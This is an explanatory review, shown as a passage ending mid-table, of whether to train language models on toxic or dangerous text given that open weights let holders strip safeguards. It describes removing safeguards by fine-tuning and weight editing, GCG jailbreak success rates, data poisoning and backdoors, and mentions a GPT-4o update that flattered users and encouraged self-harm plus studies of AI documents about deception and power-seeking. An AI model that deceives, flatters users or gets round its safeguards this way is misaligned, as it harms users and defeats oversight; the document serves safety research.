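# Training language models on harmful text when their weights may be released and their safeguards removed

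## Pretraining, safeguards and open weights

Deliberately harmful pretraining means adding harmful text to the corpus on which a language model is first trained, or knowingly keeping it there, to gain some benefit. The text might be racist abuse from a web forum or a paper on the genetics of dangerous viruses. Developers commonly filter out at least the abuse, since a model tends to reproduce what its corpus contains. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued instead for including toxic text. In its experiments, a model trained partly on toxic forum posts was easier to steer away from toxic output afterwards.

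This helps only while the steering stays in place. Many developers now publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the steering. Under these conditions, some researchers would include harmful text in training, some would leave it out, and some would keep the information but present it in a different form.

### From corpus to assistant

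Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over all positions in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers outside the field, explains the loss as how "surprised" the model is. In its example, a model that has just processed "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants" and 3% to "students". The loss at that position is about 2.5 if the next token is "participants" and about 3.5 if it is "students".

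This loss formula does not depend on whether the text is true, decent or safe. Getting better at predicting a slur lowers the loss in the same way as getting better at predicting a chemical formula.

After pretraining, a model is called a base model. It treats an instruction as text to continue, so given the line "Explain photosynthesis", it may write more exam questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, using the same next-token objective as before. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used roughly 13,000 of these pairs, and modern developers often use millions. Preference training usually follows. People compare several answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give answers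 of that kind. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler method that trains the model on the comparisons themselves, without a second network. Developers teach refusal with the same methods, by including harmful requests and answers that decline them among the examples.

Many developers add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard meaning, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives a working definition of it as an intermediate phase on more specialised data, with a corpus smaller than that used for pretraining and larger than that used for post-training. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), with 375 billion parameters, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in mid-training, and 330 billion in the supervised part of post-training, which is about 2% of the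 pretraining figure.

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, and that knowledge is hard to remove later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites experiments supporting both points. Post-training mainly changes how likely the model is to use what it has already learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) opens with a passage from an earlier paper that likens the product of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. That comparison is probably too strong for skills, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) attributes a growing part of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used, with mathematics and coding among the clearest cases. It fits better for the facts and habits of language that a model picks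 up over trillions of tokens, which are what harmful text in the corpus would affect.

### Where safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. Where a safeguard is located determines who controls it once someone other than the developer has the weights.

| Location | Examples | Control once others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | Filtering | The developer's omission stands, but a holder can train the missing material back in |
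| In the weights | Refusal training, preference training, unlearning | They come with the download, and a holder can alter them |
| Around the model | Prompts, steering, classifiers on inputs and outputs | A holder decides whether to run them at all |

Filtering means removing chosen documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, checked every document against a list of technical terms, and in one version of their pipeline a small classifier then checked the flagged documents again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call measures at this stage uniquely durable because nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Somebody can still teach the model that capability, however. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks data curation among the best current methods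 for keeping a model benign after others modify it, but says researchers do not yet understand for which capabilities it works.

Refusal training, preference training and unlearning all change a model's weights. In unlearning, a developer trains or edits a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Every copy of the model includes these safeguards, but anyone who has a copy can also change the weights that contain them.

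Some safeguards act while the model runs. A developer can put standing instructions in the prompt, or use one classifier to screen users' requests and another to screen the model's answers. Another such safeguard, steering, changes the model's internal computation. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Some attributes of the text, such as toxicity, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. Steering shifts the activations along such a direction at each step of generation. Li and colleagues did this at 30 of the model's attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another) and tried three strengths of shift. The software that runs the model applies the shift without changing the weights, so a person who downloads only the weights does not get it.

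While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer controls its safeguards and can also check who its customers are and cut off those who abuse the service. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that access rules and controls on inputs and outputs don't constrain a model that people run for themselves. Tse and colleagues see the websites that host models, and the companies that build products on them, as the main remaining points of control. However, restrictions on use often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the result under a new name. Tse and colleagues think outer safeguards are still worth publishing alongside the weights because they prevent accidents and deter people with little skill, but these safeguards do almost nothing to stop a determined user.

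### Harmful text on purpose, by accident and by attack

Web text contains plenty of harmful material that no developer chose, and filters miss some of it. Casper and colleagues attribute this to classification errors, the number of languages on the internet, and the fact that a passage's harmfulness often depends on its context. The harmful text that remains is accidental contamination, even if the developer knows that some abuse survived the filter and does not think another pass is worthwhile, because the developer expects no benefit from training on it.

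In data poisoning, outsiders plant text where a developer is likely to collect it. They may aim to weaken the model's safety training generally or to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Tse and colleagues name adversarial content in pretraining data as a threat to safety training. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many parties, any of which could insert a backdoor.

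A developer who deliberately includes harmful text knows what was included and how much, and can test for its effect. But the same documents in the same quantity should affect the model the same way whether or not they were included on purpose, so experiments on contaminated corpora are also evidence about deliberate inclusion.

"Harmful text" covers two kinds of text. One is offensive language, such as a forum post that insults an ethnic group with a slur. For this kind, Li and colleagues added posts from 4chan, an anonymous and largely unmoderated forum, to C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Developers worry that the model will tend to use such language. The other kind is dangerous knowledge, such as a workable laboratory procedure for making a virus spread more easily between mammals. Here they worry that the model can supply precise details that a person lacks and could use to cause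 serious harm, even if it phrases them politely.

### How weights get out

Weights leave a developer's control when the developer releases them for download, when someone with legitimate access leaks them, or when an intruder or disloyal employee steals them. Bengio and colleagues expect stolen weights to pose much the same risks as released ones, possibly without any of the precautions a developer would take before a planned release.

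Developers can release a model gradually. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Once the weights are published, a developer cannot recall them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A hosting site can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but copies on private machines and other sites remain.

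A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. The people who choose the corpus before training starts may therefore not know who will eventually have the weights. Their choice will affect the model for as long as any copy exists.

### What a holder of the weights can do

The simplest way to remove safeguards is to run the model without the outer ones (the classifiers, system prompt and steering), which requires no change to the model.

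Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can weaken a model's refusals or add knowledge. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published in November 2025, cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make models resist misuse. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which even harmless, commonly used datasets eroded a model's safety training, so a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents may weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

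Someone who holds the weights can also edit the model directly, by changing chosen weights or removing parts of the network, or can steer its activations towards harmful output that the developer had steered them away from. Casper and colleagues list several more methods, including merging two models and compressing one. They assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the developer can only increase the computing power, data and skill needed to do it. The amount needed is usually called tamper resistance.

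The largest open models need expensive hardware to run and more to fine-tune, which keeps most individuals from modifying them. But a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result, so few others need to pay to do it themselves. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models on public sites whose makers fine-tuned them specifically to disable safeguards.

Closed models can also be vulnerable to fine-tuning attacks, because some developers sell fine-tuning as a service while keeping the weights to themselves. Casper and colleagues note that several of the published attacks used such services. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore seem to draw the line too neatly when they treat changes to weights and activations as a threat to open-weight models alone. The developer of a closed model can at least monitor what customers submit for fine-tuning, and can withdraw the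 service.

### Measuring the benefit and the risk

Studies in this area repeatedly use ToxiGen, RealToxicityPrompts and MMLU. ToxiGen is a set of short statements about minority groups, some toxic and some harmless, with human labels. Researchers use it to test whether a model can recognise toxicity and to prompt the model for toxic output. RealToxicityPrompts supplies the openings of sentences, which the model completes, and an automatic classifier scores the completions for toxicity. MMLU, the usual measure of general ability, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and social sciences.

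WMDP-Bio is a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Subject experts wrote its multiple-choice questions on topics close to biological weapons, such as virology with both medical and military uses. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. A high score shows that a model is familiar with the field around the dangerous material. This is weaker evidence than a test of the material itself would give, but researchers can publish the questions safely. Researchers can also measure a model's cross-entropy loss on harmful text it has not seen, which shows how well it predicts such text and requires no questions or answers.

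The same model can score very differently on such tests depending on whether its safeguards are active. Li and colleagues found their benefit in models with steering switched on; without it, the base model's output grew more toxic as the share of forum posts rose. O'Brien and colleagues, who argue for filtering, tested their models after fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed, as an attacker would. The benefit of harmful data is thus measured with safeguards that are absent when the risk from open weights is measured.

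## The case for including harmful text

The argument for keeping harmful text starts from the drawbacks of filtering it out. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently curated versions of two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. To filter for toxicity, they scored every document with Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on comments from online forums. It rates from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning profane, insulting or threatening. They tried five thresholds, removing the documents that scored above each one. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic output but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on that task.

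Filtering out toxic text also lowered performance on question answering, mostly on subjects unrelated to toxicity. Average performance fell by 0.7% when the filter removed 5% of C4, by 2.0% when it removed 24%, and by 2.7% when it removed 39%. The lightest filter, which removed 2%, made almost no difference. Longpre and colleagues warn that the drop could be due to the filtered models having less training data. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores raised average performance by 1.7%. Models trained on data filtered in this reversed way were also the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset tested.

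The kind of text a filter removes may matter as much as the amount. In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average and scored higher for text quality, possibly because books contain strong language and erotic passages. Some of the lost performance may therefore come from removing novels, and adding abusive forum posts would not restore that part.

Li and colleagues at Harvard asked whether this trade-off survives post-training. Few people use a base model directly, so they measured how toxic a model is after its developer has prompted, steered or fine-tuned it. They also drew on earlier findings that alignment training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output but leaves it in place. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman and colleagues had similarly found that further training on selected text made a model less likely to produce toxic language unprompted,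 but that the right prompt could still elicit it. If later training can't erase what a model has learned about toxicity, the Harvard group reasoned, a developer might do better to strengthen that knowledge, so that the model represents toxicity clearly enough for someone to control it.

### Features as directions

The proposed mechanism depends on the directions in activation space that steering uses. A concept with such a direction, such as toxicity, is called a feature. If x is the vector of activations at some point in the model and v is a unit vector along the feature's direction, the dot product v · x measures how strongly the feature is present.

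A space with M dimensions can contain at most M directions at right angles to one another. Models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Editing the activations to suppress one feature can therefore affect others. Suppose the toxicity direction has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction of some harmless feature. Moving the activations a distance α away from toxicity then lowers the reading for the harmless feature by 0.8α, so the edit suppresses both features almost equally. With a dot product of 0.1, the harmless feature's reading would fall by only an eighth as much.

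Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max over all j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Since the vectors have length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. A feature at right angles to all the others has an entanglement of 0, and one that shares a direction with another feature has an entanglement of 1. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones. If two features point in opposite directions, pushing one down pushes the other up.

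When there are more features than dimensions, some entanglement is unavoidable. A result from signal theory called the Welch bound sets a minimum for the most entangled feature in the set. For N features in M dimensions, its entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) M))

Three features in a plane, for instance, give √(1/4) = 0.5, which is their entanglement when their lines are 60 degrees apart. One feature can be less entangled than this if the others are more entangled. If two of the three directions are only 10 degrees apart and the third is at right angles to the line midway between them, the third has an entanglement of about 0.09 and the other two about 0.98. The Harvard group hypothesized that the amount of training data determines which features get the less entangled positions.

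### The toy experiment

The first test of this used tiny transformers with four layers and only four dimensions in their main stream of activations. The training data came from three cyclic Markov chains, processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each chain moved among the same four symbols by its own rule and could produce four distinct sequences, each counted as one feature. With N = 12 features and M = 4 dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

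Li and colleagues varied how much data one of the three chains contributed relative to the other two, and trained ten networks with different random seeds on each mixture. When that chain contributed little, its features were highly entangled. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. That is nearly twice the theoretical minimum, so these networks were far from spreading their features evenly.

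By analogy, toxicity is the scarce feature in a cleaned corpus such as C4, and its direction may lie close to those of unrelated, more common concepts. Strong steering against toxicity would then damage those concepts too. The toy result supports only part of this argument, because it shows a scarce feature catching up with the others as its data increases but gives no reason to expect further gains after that.

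*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2025) provides similar evidence from real language models, though for facts rather than tone. It studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. The more often a relation's two terms appeared together in the pretraining corpus, the more likely the model was to represent the relation linearly, at every phase of pretraining. This is a correlation, but it connects frequency in the corpus with the kind of representation that steering needs.

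### Forum posts in the corpus

For the main experiment, the Harvard group pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from none to 25%, so the total training data grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained on each mixture twice with different seeds, and each run took under 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. They included 25% to make sure the range contained the best proportion, but they don't recommend using that much.

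The forum posts did little damage to the models' general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52% for every mixture. Scores on individual tests varied more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the clean model scored 58% and the model trained with 10% toxic data scored 50%. Because the toxic mixtures contained more text in total, the researchers also compared checkpoints with equal numbers of training tokens on MMLU. Accuracy rose from 31.2% with no toxic data to 32.8% at 20%, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. These differences are small, and guessing would score about 25%. The models got steadily better at detecting toxic statements in ToxiGen as the share of forum posts grew.

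The group used probes to test whether the model had come to represent toxicity more clearly. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. A linear probe learns a vector w and a number b, and labels a text toxic when w · x + b is above zero, where x is the vector of activations for that text. The boundary between the two labels is flat, so high accuracy means that toxic and harmless texts already lie in different regions of the activation space. The vector w gives a direction for toxicity.

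Li and colleagues took 8,960 ToxiGen statements, recorded the output of all 384 attention heads at the last token of each, and trained one probe per head on four fifths of the statements. They measured each probe's accuracy on the rest. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% forum posts than in the clean one. This gain is small, but the model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters more for steering because steering changes only the best heads. They also found the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic words among them for the clean model and 11 for the other.

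It is reasonable to infer that less entanglement made Olmo-1B easier to steer, but nobody has tested it directly. The group measured entanglement, meaning how far the toxicity direction overlaps with other features, only in the toy networks. Probe accuracy shows how well toxic text separates from harmless text, which is a different property. The probe comparison also used the 25% model, while the best steering results came from the 10% model.

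### Steering the models

Li and colleagues ranked all 384 heads by how accurately a probe on each one detected toxicity, and steered the top 30. They replaced each chosen head's output x with x − αd, where d is the head's toxicity direction and α sets the strength. They call this method inference-time intervention, and label strengths of 4, 8 and 12 weak, medium and strong.

Each model completed 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective API scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100. Cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text measured damage to general ability. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% forum posts. Lower is better in every column. "Prompt" means a standing instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content.

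| Safeguard | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% toxic: ToxiGen | 10% toxic: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% toxic: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
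| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without a safeguard, the model trained on forum posts is clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the safeguards in the table it is less toxic. The contrast is most striking with weak steering, which lowers the forum-trained model's ToxiGen score from 49.50 to 16.25 and the clean model's only from 41.40 to 36.30. The loss rises by just 0.03 in both cases.

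The comparison is less favourable at higher strengths, because steering raises the toxic-trained model's loss more than the clean model's. Medium steering raises it by 0.23, against 0.12 for the clean model, and strong steering by 0.61, against 0.28. Under strong steering, the toxic-trained model's loss rises from 2.62 to 3.23, so the geometric mean probability it gives the correct next token falls from about 7.3% to about 4.0%. A model that has lost this much fluency may score low on toxicity partly because its output makes less sense.

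Comparing settings with similar losses is fairer. Medium steering of the toxic-trained model gives a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 from strong steering of the clean model. At these settings, the toxic-trained model does much better on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). With lighter steering, it has a modest advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, reaching a score of about 20 at a loss of 2.65, compared with 2.72 for the clean model. The probes learned from ToxiGen statements, which may partly explain the larger benefit on ToxiGen if the steering directions came from those probes.

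The losses also raise doubt about the mechanism. If the toxicity direction overlapped less with other features in the toxic-trained model, shifting along it should have done less collateral damage, but at medium and strong settings it did more. This evidence is inconclusive because the same setting may shift the two models by different amounts.

Li and colleagues also compared their approach with two earlier methods, both from Prabhumoye and colleagues, that label the pretraining text instead of adding to it. MEDA attaches a numerical toxicity score to each passage, and INST attaches a sentence that labels it as toxic or non-toxic. When the model is in use, a developer starts the prompt with the label for harmless text. MEDA scored 22.02 on ToxiGen and 28.32 on RealToxicityPrompts, with a loss of 2.71. INST scored 18.99 and 30.09, with a loss of 2.73. Weak steering of the toxic-trained model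 beat both methods on all three measures. Tagging is one of several ways to keep harmful text in an altered form, and later tagging methods do better than these two.

### Fine-tuning, preference training and adversarial prompts

The group also tested whether the benefit extended beyond prompts and steering, to supervised fine-tuning on general instruction datasets and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the UltraFeedback dataset.

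| Share of forum posts | Fine-tuned: ToxiGen | Fine-tuned: RealToxicityPrompts | Fine-tuned: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

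The gain is slight with fine-tuning, about two points on each test at the 10% share, but large with DPO. With DPO, the score on RealToxicityPrompts falls from 29.67 to 13.02, while loss rises by only 0.02. The model is then less toxic than the same model under medium steering, and has a lower loss. Steering works better on ToxiGen.

The DPO result is probably the best evidence for deliberately including harmful text when training an open-weight model, because DPO's improvement is in the weights that users download, while steering has to be applied when the model runs. The result also makes the finding less dependent on inference-time intervention, since the toxic-trained models responded much more strongly to DPO even though it makes no explicit use of a toxicity direction.

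The group then ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request, on 200 requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the 10% toxic model. Under strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%.

Steering accounts for most of that improvement. The forum posts account for the difference between 46% and 38.5%, which is 15 requests out of 200 and could easily be chance. The toxic-trained model also loses the most fluency under strong steering, so some attacks may have failed because it could no longer write a coherent answer.

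GCG is a white-box attack, so the attacker has access to the model's internals. Someone with that access could also switch the steering off, but Li and colleagues assume that it stays on throughout the attack. They do report how each base model behaves without steering, but they never try to undo the safeguards they have added, for example by fine-tuning a model on toxic text after DPO. Yet they cite research in which even unintentional fine-tuning largely removed the effects of alignment training. Their one-sentence impact statement covers the benefits to society of less toxic models and does not discuss released weights.

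### Dose, scale and scoring

Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of forum posts rose to 10%, then climbed again but stayed below the clean model's level. With fine-tuning and DPO, the best results came at 10% or 15%. The toy experiment does not explain the upturn, and the group leaves the relationship between frequency and steerability for future work. They advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

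Matching Olmo-1B's 10% share of toxic text would be hard for a large model. That share came to roughly two billion tokens for Olmo-1B. For K2-Horizon, which had 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, it would be 1.5 trillion, probably far more forum abuse than anyone could collect. But the total amount may matter more than the share. If so, a corpus of K2-Horizon's size would need only one toxic token in 7,000 to match Olmo-1B's amount. An imperfectly filtered web corpus may well contain that much already, in which case a developer would gain little by adding more. The experiment doesn't show whether share or amount matters more, because the two rose together.

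The results also rest on one automated scorer, Perspective API, which sometimes labels neutral text as toxic. A model could lower its score by avoiding the words that the scorer reacts to while expressing the same contempt more politely. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) tested newer steering methods on models including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, using other measures of toxicity. Steering achieved relative reductions of up to 43% as measured by a different classifier and 42% as judged by a language model, without loss of general ability compared with unsteered models. So steering against toxicity works on models several times larger than Olmo-1B, and other scorers can detect the effect. However, those experiments used existing models, so they cannot show whether toxic pretraining data made those models easier to steer.

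### Later tests

The studies from 2025 and 2026 that come closest to testing the claim all change the kind of text as well as the size of the model. In the largest, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. The harmful text, about 1% of the corpus, consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or otherwise misbehave. They tested each model on thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the system's developers intend.

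Before post-training, the model trained with added misalignment documents chose the misaligned action 51% of the time on scenarios like those in the documents, against 45% for a model trained on the ordinary corpus. On other scenarios, both models chose it 40% of the time. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as Li's group proposed, early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

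This is the best support for the claim from a larger model, but when the researchers added the documents only near the end of base-model training, the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training. This seriously qualifies the finding, because a developer who adds harmful text late could get the opposite of the intended effect. The main result also comes from one training run per mixture, and the researchers could not explain why misalignment in the same model dropped early in mid-training, while it was still receiving the documents. Documents about AI systems that behave well worked much better, reducing misaligned choices before post-training from 45% to 9%.

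Late exposure to harmful text can make refusals more durable when the text also explains what is wrong. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers, followed by critiques or revisions. After fine-tuning, it refused harmful requests no more often than a copy that had received ordinary web text. The researchers then applied DPO on general preference data, which lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the other. The protection depended on this text coming last, and almost disappeared when the text was a very small fraction of all the training so far.

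Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reached a similar conclusion about exposure with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of those compared. The others were also trained on rewritten harmful passages and examples of refusals, and the earlier these appeared in training, the more easily a linear probe could separate safe from unsafe text. That fits the Harvard group's account of how representations form. The results don't support training on raw abuse in particular, because the harmful material had been rewritten and the examples of refusals may account for much of the improvement.

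*IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes the opposite approach to adding toxic text. Its method estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic behaviour and suppresses their influence during training. The resulting models were up to 10 times less toxic than models trained without it, and up to 3 times less toxic than models treated with DPO or similar methods. The experiments used different models and settings from those on Olmo-1B, so the figures don't show which approach is better. But developers can greatly reduce toxicity without adding toxic text, and so without starting from a base model that is more toxic than usual.

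The claim that exposure to harmful text makes models easier to control looks weakest for knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model filtered token by token refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model filtered by whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

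Rathi and Radford consider their findings consistent with the results on toxicity. Insults mostly use words that also appear in harmless text, so a model has to learn from examples to recognise them in context. To refuse a technical subject, it may only need to notice unfamiliar vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues likewise suspect that filtering is better suited to unwanted scientific knowledge than to toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. But filtering makes finer control harder. In Rathi and Radford's tests, probes on the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as probes on the unfiltered one, but did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to discuss one of those subjects and refuse the other would have to leave some medical text in the training data.

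## The case for leaving dangerous material out

Developers can train a model to withhold dangerous information, but anyone who has the weights can train it to provide that information again. Supporters of filtering would rather remove the information from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that hasn't learned how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help anyone make one even if it never refuses a request. Removing a model's safeguards doesn't restore information that was filtered out. To add it back, an attacker needs suitable data as well as computing power.

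O'Brien and colleagues argue for leaving out dangerous material only when it is precise technical knowledge, and they claim only that filtering resists tampering. By their definition, filtering resists an attack if the filtered model, after the attack, still scores lower on the dangerous subject than a model trained without the filter. They don't expect a filtered model to withstand fine-tuning on unlimited good data, but they hope it will withstand attackers who have little of it.

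Until 2025 there was little public evidence on whether filtering works. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". But neither OpenAI nor the other developers who mentioned such filters disclosed how much they had removed or what difference it made. *Deep Ignorance* came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stella Biderman, one of its co-authors, told Fortune that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive, and that the companies able to pay for it keep their pretraining secret to protect themselves from competitors and copyright claims.

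### A word list and a classifier

The filter had to find text on the biology behind biological weapons among about 410 million web documents. Having a large language model assess every document would have cost too much, so O'Brien and colleagues started with a simple word search. To build the list of search terms, they used 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP-Bio's creators had collected on the benchmark's subjects. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers, then review the terms and keep only those relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 entries, such as "viral assembly" and "phage library".

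The search flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a test on labelled documents, it flagged 98% of those on the target subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those subjects.

A second stage could reduce these false alarms. The researchers fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small text classifier, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge might appear on the web in other forms, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some papers as lectures, articles and exams. The classifier then estimated the probability that each flagged document contained the material they wanted to remove. They set the threshold for removal at about 1% because they preferred removing too much to removing too little.

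As a result, the filter discarded a lot of harmless text even with the classifier in place. For example, it removed an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the Covid-19 pandemic cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about how to stop others from reading a program's source code.

Building both stages and running them on the whole corpus took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. About two thirds of that went to preparing the classifier's training data, a step a developer would not have to repeat for the next model.

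### The training runs

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, the first 500 billion of which were web text. The last 50 billion were a mid-training mixture, half web text and half academic papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of instructions with answers. This mixture contained more science than usual because the researchers wanted the unfiltered model to learn enough biology for filtering to make a difference. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors.

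The "strong filter" used only the word search, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The "weak filter" treated the pretraining documents the same way but added the classifier for mid-training, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced those documents with others that the word search had flagged but the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science similar.

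The filtered models trained twice on a small part of their data, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Differences between the models therefore can't be due to the amount of training data, as they could have been in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues.

### Taking the guesswork out of WMDP-Bio

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger language models only the answer options, without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. A filter might therefore remove all the relevant knowledge and still seem to have failed. The researchers made two stricter versions of the test.

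The first version, called "robust", leaves out the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question, and keeps the other 868. Random guessing would have produced only about 20 such correct answers by all three models.

In the second, called cloze, the model never sees the options side by side. The researchers measure how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its answer. A long answer has a lower total probability simply because it contains more tokens, so they correct for length. An option a of length n, following a question q, gets the score

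(1/n) Σ log p(a_t | q, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

where the sum runs over the tokens of the option. They excluded 197 questions that don't work in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept 1,076.

The unfiltered model scored 53% on the original benchmark, 43% on the robust version and 36% on the cloze version. Much of its apparent knowledge of biology was skill at multiple-choice tests.

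### Scores before any attack

The last column of the table averages MMLU with tests of physical common sense, everyday reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. Lower scores are better in the two WMDP-Bio columns.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
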